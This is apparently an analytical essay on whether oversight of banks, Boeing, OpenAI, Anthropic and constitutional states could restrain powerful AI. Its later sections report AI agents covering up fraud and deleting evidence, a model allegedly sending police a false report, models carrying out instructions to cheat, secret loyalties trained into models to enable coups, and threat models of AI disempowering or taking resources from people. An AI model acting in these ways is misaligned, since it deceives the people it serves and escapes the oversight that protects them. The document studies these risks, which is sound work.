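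Supervisors had 31 open warnings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). But supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth. Its assets had tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion, and for much of that time the Federal Reserve examined it under guidelines for smaller firms. In 2021 the bank's growth moved it to a team for large banks, which needed time to form its own view and inherited a record that described the bank as well managed. An AI developer's growth can also make its supervisors' assessment out of date, probably faster than the bank's did.

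Officials still disagree about why nobody made Silicon Valley Bank fix its weaknesses. The 2023 review partly blamed the Federal Reserve's decision to loosen standards after a 2018 law, which it said made staff slower to escalate problems. An independent review by the consultancy Starling rejects that explanation. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026), Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Senator Elizabeth Warren called Starling's review an attempt to rewrite history and justify deregulation. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right, because the Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes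 the preliminary findings as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. Michelle Bowman, the official who presented those findings, has also cut the supervision division by about 30%, which is easier to justify if the problem was a timid culture rather than weak rules.

The two accounts agree that officials had much of the information and acted too late, and Starling's explanation could plausibly apply to any supervisor. An examiner who orders a healthy bank to sell its bonds will face angry managers and perhaps a reprimand, while one who waits will usually be fine, because most weak banks survive and the blame for a failure is spread among many people. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to report every month any matter on which they were unsure whether to act, so at least someone more senior learns of the doubt. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision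 overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) covers Bowman's testimony of 30 November, in which she again used the review to explain the restructuring.

### Boeing and the engineers who certified their own aircraft

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the facts, but in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the people who had them worked for the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. It has too few engineers to do all the checking itself, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff.

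The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The first design worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment sent to the FAA still described the weaker version, and the FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

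The FAA had used delegation for decades while flying became far safer. It worked badly in this case because a late change made an earlier assessment wrong, and the system relied on people inside Boeing to report problems. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees who did the delegated work said they had experienced undue pressure. AI developers also run most of the safety tests on their own models, and they can change a model or the tools around it much faster than Boeing could change an aircraft.

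Boeing's internal checks also failed. Its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue the directors for breach of their duty of oversight, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid, so the directors lost very little. The duty may still have done some good by giving other boards a costly example to avoid, but in this case shareholders enforced it only after two crashes.

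The FAA took back the final check of each new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of one in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Closer inspection of the factory could have caught the fault. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing do some of the final checks again, in alternate weeks.

### Disasters too rare to count

Levine and colleagues could measure a 9% fall in injuries because injuries happen often. Nobody can run the same study on bank collapses, let alone on AI catastrophes. Suppose ten frontier developers operate under close supervision for ten years, or 100 company-years, without a disaster. If each company had an independent 2% chance of a disaster every year, the probability of such a record would be 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The usual standard of evidence requires less than 5%, so the record would not rule out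 a 2% risk. Yet at that level of risk, the ten companies together would have an 18% chance of at least one disaster in any given year.

Aviation gets round this partly because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Pilots and mechanics report many small faults that could bring down an aircraft in a worse combination, and engineers can correct these without waiting for crashes. The same method might work for AI if small failures resemble large ones and developers report the small ones. Like Weil's penalties for near misses, it would not help against a system that behaves well only while it has to.

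Premise 3 therefore holds up reasonably well for frequent harms that an inspector can recognise. For rare and very large harms, the evidence is mostly case histories of failures. Silicon Valley Bank and the MAX show how supervision can break down, but they don't show how often supervisors have prevented similar failures. The savings-bank study comes closest to filling this gap, because the loss of supervisors there raised the number and cost of failures. However, the government could pay for the losses from those failures.

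### OpenAI's board

No official supervises AI developers the way the Federal Reserve supervises banks, so their internal checks matter more. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but kept the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors owed their duty to the mission and could, in theory, let investors lose all their money if the mission required it.

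On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them but giving few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and offered all of them jobs. Many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back in charge within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the dismissal was within the directors' discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required it, and that it had not arisen from worries about product safety.

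Although Altman's removal from OpenAI is a poor test of whether a board would stop a dangerous model, it shows how little a legal power can be worth when the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere. The directors could remove Altman, but they could not keep OpenAI running without him. A bank supervisor does not have this problem, because a closed bank's employees cannot reopen it elsewhere.

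OpenAI proposed in 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had a say because charity law, which applies to nonprofits in every field, makes them guardians of a nonprofit's assets. In an October 2025 restructuring, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors.

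The attorneys general also obtained several conditions. On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and even halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the business's board but can observe its meetings. The company must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance. Officials obtained these duties about AI models through law written for charities, so the episode supports premise 4 better than premise 5.

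The weak point is that the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the restructuring, so a Foundation director who wanted to overrule the business would usually have sat on its board too. The power to halt a release also could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Rob Bonta, who negotiated California's conditions, is now suing over that attack. If OpenAI lost control of its agents as often as he alleges, the committee either did not hear about many of these incidents or failed to prevent further ones.

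### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but that status constrains it less than the name suggests. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain what the status does. Elon Musk offered so much for the company in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse such an offer because the law allows them to put the public first, though it seldom requires them to. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, so members of the public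 who bear the risk cannot.

Anthropic has an unusual check called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by outsiders who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust can choose four of the seven directors and block some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors can't choose them. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

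The trust can lose this majority if some of its seats are empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board on 7 October, before the company sold shares to the public. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one more director. If the trust's three directors had voted together against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the casting vote, so the trust could not outvote the managers it was supposed to check without filling its fourth seat.

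The trust agreement is not public, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's filing of October 2026 gave seven of its founders a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If that share counts in votes about the trust, outside investors cannot overturn the trust without the founders. That protects the trustees from outside investors but makes them more dependent on the people who run the company. One co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the voting group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

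Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Google put in about $10 billion of this and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both are suppliers that earn more when Anthropic buys more computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions.

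Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Delaying a new model for six months would now be very costly, because the company would still have to pay rent on the computers. A bank examiner who ordered something similar would have legal authority and a salary from outside the bank, while the trust's directors would have to persuade or outvote colleagues who need the revenue.

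## Constitutional limits on states as a precedent

If Anthropic's managers ignored the legal powers of its trust, the trustees could go to court, and the state would enforce the ruling. Nobody can enforce limits on a state in the same way. *Griliches Lectures* (Robinson, 2020) quotes John Locke, who raised this problem in the seventeenth century. Locke wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler to protect them from one another are guarding against polecats and foxes while offering themselves to lions. Premise 3 covers states as well as corporations, so it needs an explanation of how anyone can restrain a state.

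### Four limits and how they fail

Suppose a president wants to jail a newspaper editor who has exposed corruption. Under the separation of powers, different people make the laws, carry them out and judge cases, so the president can neither invent a new crime nor decide whether the editor is guilty. Judicial review lets judges strike down unconstitutional laws, which protects the editor even if the legislature sides with the president. Elections let voters remove the president without a war and give rival politicians a reason to publicise the case. Under federalism, regional governments have their own taxes, police and staff, so the editor may find a governor willing and able to oppose the president.

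All of these can fail. If one party controls both the presidency and the legislature, the two may not check each other in practice. Judges have no army to enforce their rulings, and a president who controls the vote count may stay in office after losing an election. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes a dilemma in the last of the four. A central government strong enough to make every region pay its share of the army is also strong enough to take over the regions' powers, while a weak one may collapse.

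There is little good evidence on how much constitutional limits achieve. Robinson thinks the evidence for checks and balances is quite weak by the standards of economics, and that the evidence for democracy is better. Countries with independent courts also differ from other countries in wealth and history, which makes the effect of the courts hard to isolate.

### Why a ruler might obey when nobody can make him

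In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that limits on a state last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Officials will find it in their interest if they expect citizens to resist a breach together. The following example uses the numbers that Cason and Mui (2012) gave his model in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*.

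Farmers and merchants each have an income of 8 a year. The ruler can seize 6 from the farmers, but half is lost in the process. He gives 1 of the remaining 3 to the merchants so that they won't resist, and keeps 2. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and the seizure fails only if both groups resist.

| Farmers | Merchants | Farmers end with | Merchants end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| resist | resist | 7 | 7 |
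| resist | accept | 1 | 9 |
| accept | resist | 2 | 8 |
| accept | accept | 2 | 9 |

Whatever the farmers do, the merchants do better by accepting. The farmers can see this, so they do not waste 1 by resisting alone. The ruler gets his money, but the country as a whole is 3 poorer.

The outcome can change if the three expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose each group resists every seizure, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If the merchants abandon the farmers, they gain 2 this year, because they end with 9 instead of 7. But the farmers will never help them again, so from next year the ruler can take 6 from each group. If the merchants value each year's income at half that of the year before, their future losses are worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which totals 6, or three times their gain. They would come out ahead only if they valued next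 year's income at less than a quarter of this year's. A ruler who expects both groups to resist therefore has no reason to attempt a seizure.

This works only if both groups regard the same acts as breaches. If the merchants think the ruler is lawfully punishing tax cheats, they will not join in resisting. A constitution can help by stating publicly what a ruler may not do, before anyone knows who the next victim will be. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to law in general. In its account, ordinary people do much of the punishing, for example by refusing to deal with an offender, and they need an institution to tell them all what counts as an offence.

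Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had attacked the Whigs with the support of the Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties combined against him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things that no monarch was allowed to do. The settlement gave Parliament a central role alongside the Crown and made judges independent of the Crown, as Douglass North and Weingast describe on PolicyEd, an educational website. The revolution also needed a Dutch army, which has no counterpart in the model.

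A bad outcome can be as stable as a good one. If the ruler always robs the farmers and everyone always accepts it, nobody gains by behaving differently. Cason and Mui also point out that rulers remember who opposed them. Merchants who stand by the farmers this year may become the victims next year, so repeated dealings help the ruler too.

They tested this on students in the United States and Australia, who played for money in groups of one ruler and two subjects. When the groups changed every round and the subjects could not communicate, rulers seized income in about 92% of the later rounds. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds cut this to 67%, and also letting the subjects message each other privately cut it to below 45%. In another version, the ruler could not track which subject had resisted, and the bribed subject resisted 30% of the time, up from 13%. In an earlier experiment,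 Cason and Mui found that rulers who could read the subjects' messages used them to choose victims (*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, 2007).

The results suggest that a government can weaken the constitutional limits on its power by reading its citizens' messages, without amending the constitution. The participants were students with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how often real citizens would rebel.

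### Whether written limits change what governments do

The best-known evidence on written limits comes from *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg 2016), which covers six political rights in 186 countries. Chilton and Versteeg expected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, to work better than rights that people hold as individuals, such as freedom from torture, and the data supported this. A union has members, money and a strong reason to defend the right to unionise, whereas a prisoner under torture can't organise anybody. Weingast's model suggests that this matters because a union can get thousands of people to resist on the same day.

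*How constitutional rights matter* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2020) includes survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five countries, among them Russia and Myanmar. *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell* (Summary, Judgment) argues that organisations can sometimes use a constitution even against an autocrat, because many autocrats want to look as if they follow the rules.

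Listing more rights in a constitution does not seem to make governments respect rights more. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained, in up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018, and compared the count with a score for how well governments respected rights in practice. Moving from a constitution with few rights (the 10th percentile) to one with many (the 90th) was associated with a score about half a standard deviation worse.

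Repressive countries might write longer lists of rights, so Chilton and Versteeg also studied 96 cases in which a country adopted a new constitution. Afterwards, countries whose new constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. Chilton and Versteeg believe the extra rights do harm but accept that they cannot prove it, because a country coming out of a violent crisis, for instance, might both demand a long list and slide back into repression.

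Their explanation is that every additional right gives a government another excuse for violating the others. Russia's 1993 constitution contains a long list of rights, and after Vladimir Putin came to power the authorities cited religious freedom and the protection of children to justify restricting speech. Such justifications make it harder for citizens to agree that a breach has happened, and Weingast's model depends on that agreement. Voters may not notice this problem. In a survey of more than 4,000 Chileans just before the referendum on a new constitution, most planned to reject the draft, but respondents generally still thought that more rights were better.

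Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years. If that rate held, one in eight would last 48 years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics, so that the losers of an election are willing to accept the result.

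The American constitution failed this test in 1860. For decades, roughly equal numbers of free and slave states had given the South a veto in the Senate. After that balance broke down and Lincoln won the presidency, eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded because slaveholders saw a direct threat to their economy, according to the *American Civil War Project*. Until then, the limits had protected slaveholders but not the about four million people who were enslaved. Such limits protect people whose resistance a government has reason to fear, and they protect others only if someone powerful takes their side.

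### Governments as the comparison for powerful AI

Grace compared AI with companies to argue that the case for AI catastrophe proves too much, but the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. If the most capable AI systems pose the greatest danger, it makes sense to compare them with the most powerful organisations, and governments have a much worse record than companies.

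Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and an official review concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers falsely show a massive Soviet attack. Governments have also killed on purpose and through reckless policy. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. Many scholars think his figure is too high, but a third of it would still be more than 50 million.

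Grace's conclusion no longer looks absurd if "government" replaces "corporation", since many sensible people fear that states will destroy civilisation in a nuclear war. Companies also have a better record partly because governments do not let them keep nuclear weapons. However, no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted for ever. Governments have so far had rivals who could outlast them, and the question is whether AI would too.

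The worst mass killers were mostly governments that nobody could vote out or take to court, which supports premise 3. But constitutional states have often treated outsiders badly. In 1943, two to three million people died in a famine in Bengal. The British Parliament had ultimate authority over Bengal, but Bengalis could not vote in its elections.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for premise 3. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, a court or the cabinet, because a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour and the usual checks would take too long. Even a country known for its separation of powers therefore gave one person control of its most destructive weapon. Governments may be tempted to make the same exception for AI systems that act faster than a committee can meet.

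Fear of retaliation has probably done more than any constitution to prevent nuclear war, and luck has helped. As with other rare disasters, eighty years without a nuclear war do not show that the danger was small. Premise 3 is reasonably convincing about how constitutional states treat their own voters, but much less convincing about how they handle their most dangerous weapons.

### Federalism for AI systems

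In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose applying constitutional design to AI itself. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. Unlike List, they do not require an actor to have beliefs or goals, so even a traffic light nearly meets their definition.

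One of their own examples shows the difficulty. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry ministers dropped it and used teachers' assessments. The algorithm had great influence over people's lives, but it had no goals and could not resist being withdrawn. Ordinary political pressure was enough to end its use, because the pressure fell on the ministers who had chosen to use it.

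Their model is James Madison, who helped design an American constitution that strengthened the central government and also divided its power. Some of their proposals spread power out. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, companies would compete with public and open-source developers, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. Others are centralised. An independent body could demand evidence, those who deploy AI would owe a duty of loyalty to the people it affects, and AI would be barred from making some decisions, such as those on criminal sentences and asylum claims.

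Nearly all of these would be AI-specific rules, so the proposal does not support premise 5. Most of them also bind the people who deploy AI rather than the AI system. Madison expected officials to defend their own powers against one another because they were ambitious. An AI system would need ambition to play this part, and that ambition would be a new danger. The proposal also includes ways to check AI directly, such as bans, kill switches and refusing to use it, but these work only while people can still carry them out.

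Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes liberal-democratic states with market economies, and they leave authoritarian states to a separate inquiry. This is a large omission, since China is one of the two leading AI powers. In a country without independent courts, a body that could demand evidence from any AI developer might give the ruling party more control.

### The state as a danger and as the enforcer

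Courts, inspectors and prosecutors belong to the state. They can act on a misbehaving company from outside, but if a government uses AI to watch its critics, the victims have to complain to another part of the same state. Premise 3 therefore relies on states twice, as powerful agents that have been restrained and as the organisations that restrain companies. If the limits on the state fail, its controls on companies may also fail, or be used against companies the government dislikes.

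AI could also weaken those limits. In the example of the farmers and merchants, the seizure fails if both groups resist, because the ruler depends on them for taxes and labour, and on soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders. If AI systems did enough of these people's work, he could win even against both groups. Resisting together would then leave the farmers with 1 instead of 2 and the merchants with 8 instead of 9, so neither group would have a reason to resist, however clearly the constitution defined a breach.

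Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues worry about a more immediate version of this. Governments take extra powers in emergencies, AI makes those powers more effective, and the AI systems may stay in use after the emergency ends. They suggest that emergency uses of AI should end automatically on a fixed date, and that independent boards should be able to stop them sooner.

Any government that controls AI developers faces the dilemma that de Figueiredo and Weingast found in federal states. An agency that can inspect every advanced model and shut down any data centre could stop a dangerous project, but a president could also use it to take over a model or ruin a critic's company. A weaker agency would be harder to abuse but less able to stop a dangerous project. A legislature could divide the power, for example by requiring a court order for a shutdown, but the judge might take days to rule on a system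 that can cause harm within hours.

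## How far organisations are kept in check by the people inside them

Premise 4 holds that the tools that restrain companies and states would also work on AI. The main objection is that these tools mostly act on people. When a court fines a company, the company changes what it does because its managers want to keep their jobs. A constitution restrains a president partly because officers and officials may refuse an illegal order. Arbital gives the example of tobacco companies, which have at times behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world but consist entirely of people, who might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them too. An organisation run by AI might have nobody who would refuse.

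### Managers who can go to prison

A company with no money can ignore a fine, but its managers can still go to prison. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts faces up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose a fraud would bring a company $100 million, and the manager who arranged it would get a $1 million bonus and a one-in-ten chance of five years in prison. The company might well profit, but many managers would refuse. Arbital gives the more extreme case of a company that has a rival's chief executive killed, where the employees who took the legal risk would get only part of the benefit. In such cases, the gap between a company's interests and its managers' protects everyone else, though economists usually treat it as a cost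 to shareholders.

An AI agent that carried out a fraud would have no career or liberty to lose. A court could still jail a manager who ordered it, so the threat of punishment remains a restraint as long as people give the orders. That restraint weakens when a manager only sets a target and lets the agent decide how to reach it, because most serious crimes require proof of intent or knowledge.

Many people seem more willing to cheat when a machine does it for them and they don't have to tell it explicitly to lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had a simple program report for them, about 75% asked for honesty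 when they had to specify which number it should report for each roll. That share fell to about half when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and nobody could earn more than 60 cents, so the figures may not carry over to serious fraud. But an instruction to raise profits is much more like setting the dial than like specifying what to report for each roll.

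Legislatures could respond by requiring less proof of what a manager knew. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to, not that he intended harm. The same approach would suit cases where a manager deploys AI agents without supervision. It would do less about conduct that no manager could have prevented, because the Court accepted being unable to prevent a violation as a defence.

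### Staff who talk

Employees also tell outsiders what their company is doing. Alexander Dyck and colleagues studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of them, more than twice the share that the federal securities regulator exposed.

A fraud is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. If 200 employees know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

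AI agents could report wrongdoing themselves, but it is unclear whether developers want them to. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that earlier safety tests mostly examined whether an agent would act against its company. A 2025 set of tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI did include two scenarios in which a model could secretly report illegal activity to the American or Chinese authorities, but did not specify what the model should do. There are good reasons to hesitate, because an agent may send the police a false report, as an Anthropic model allegedly did in Philadelphia, and one that informs on its users could be very useful to a police state.

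*I must delete the evidence* examined how AI agents act when a company's interests conflict with the law, and found some that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. A company that replaces its staff with such agents loses people who might have reported its crimes and gains help in destroying the evidence.

Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Two managers can agree on a fraud in conversation without leaving a record, whereas an instruction to an AI agent usually produces one. An investigator who could read those records might learn more than any employee would have revealed. The records are useful only if the company has to keep them and its agents cannot delete them.

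### Orders that people will not carry out

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether human and machine agents would cheat on request. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language telling a person or a machine how to report their die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the writers did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. Another experiment replaced the dice with a tax return, on which participants declared their earnings and paid 35% to the Red Cross.

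Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. Adding a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong worked well on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, but the other three still mostly complied in the dice experiment. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company could add such bans automatically, but it would have to think of every kind of cheating in advance.

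All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems companies use in late 2026. The reason for the gap is more likely to last. People bring a conscience to work that their employer did not give them, while a model refuses only what its training leads it to refuse. Customers may also prefer models that refuse less. In another experiment, participants saw how agents had reported earlier rolls and then chose one. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

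Refusal is also less effective when agents work in teams. Shen and colleagues found that single agents refused more often than teams did, and that when one agent in a team refused, the others carried on without it. Teams still behaved less ethically than single agents even when agents were asked to review the work.

A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), looks at diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Social scientists have studied it among bystanders who fail to help a stranger. The paper concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it, much as a company might make one manager answerable for safety. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a related effect in dilemmas where harming one person would benefit several others. All six models tested found the harm more acceptable after discussing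 it in pairs or threes than when reasoning alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, though apparently for different reasons.

### Soldiers who might not obey

Refusal matters most when the order comes from a government. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Members, some of whom had climbed over fences to get in, voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

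Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because AI systems could eventually do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that looked law-abiding, and wait for the government to use it. Or a few people with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup and hack any systems that could stop them.

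AI would also remove the delay that comes with human troops. Yoon's soldiers had to travel, break into the parliament building and decide how much force to use, which gave members time to vote. Machines that could seal the building within minutes would not have given them that time.

No army can yet do without soldiers, and people inside the government could object at each step towards replacing them. But they would have to object when the army bought the systems, which would then look like a way to save money and lives, because it would be too late once someone gave an illegal order. Anyone who relied on AI to seize power would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust it afterwards, with few human supporters left to help control it.

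Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share access to the most powerful capabilities among several bodies. They also want governments to prevent any one person from controlling all of a country's military AI. These proposals apply the old constitutional idea of separation of powers to software, but somebody would have to write new rules to put them into practice.

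### Gradual disempowerment

A coup needs a plotter. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if nobody was trying to take it from them. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly by being needed, since none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
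3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby against the taxes that support them.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the power to influence their future, and eventually even the means to stay alive.

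Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. A ruler who taxes wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and at work, but a ruler who sells oil needs them much less. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests good institutions can outlast a government's need for its people's taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example does not show what would happen if a government had no need of its people.

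The fullest reply is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes that accept much of the argument but doubt its last step. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax away more than half of it. AI might produce most films and books, but people with money would still decide which ones succeed. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, most people could lose power but a small group would keep it. The writer guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from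 misaligned AI.

That offers little reassurance to anyone outside the small group. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by American households, so if all income came from capital, most people would depend on income redistributed through taxes and on the goodwill of those who set them.

Shares also have value only if someone enforces the owner's rights. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect people from an AI that aims to take their resources only if the AI would lose more, from doing without people and from a conflict combined, than the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10% of what the economy can produce. If the AI would lose 8% without their work and 5% in a conflict, it would lose 13% to gain 10%. Once it can do their work itself, it would lose only the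 5%, so it would gain by taking their share. Courts and police can increase what the AI would lose in a conflict, but if AI systems staff them, people's safety depends on how those systems behave. The result does not cover an AI that does not aim to take what people own, which is the kind alignment researchers hope to produce.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also makes a case for the other side. It describes a scenario in which about twenty leading developers, and hundreds of firms adapting their models, compete with one another. The AI systems pursue their own aims whenever they can get away with it, though they are not trying to seize power. The firms that tolerate this grow faster, and people come to believe that it is harmless or even fair to the AI. Those who object use less AI, so they lose money and influence. Each year a little more of the economy serves purposes that nobody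 would have chosen. The writer found this story more convincing than expected. It requires people to ignore good evidence for a long time, which is easier to believe of a whole society than of a few well-advised leaders.

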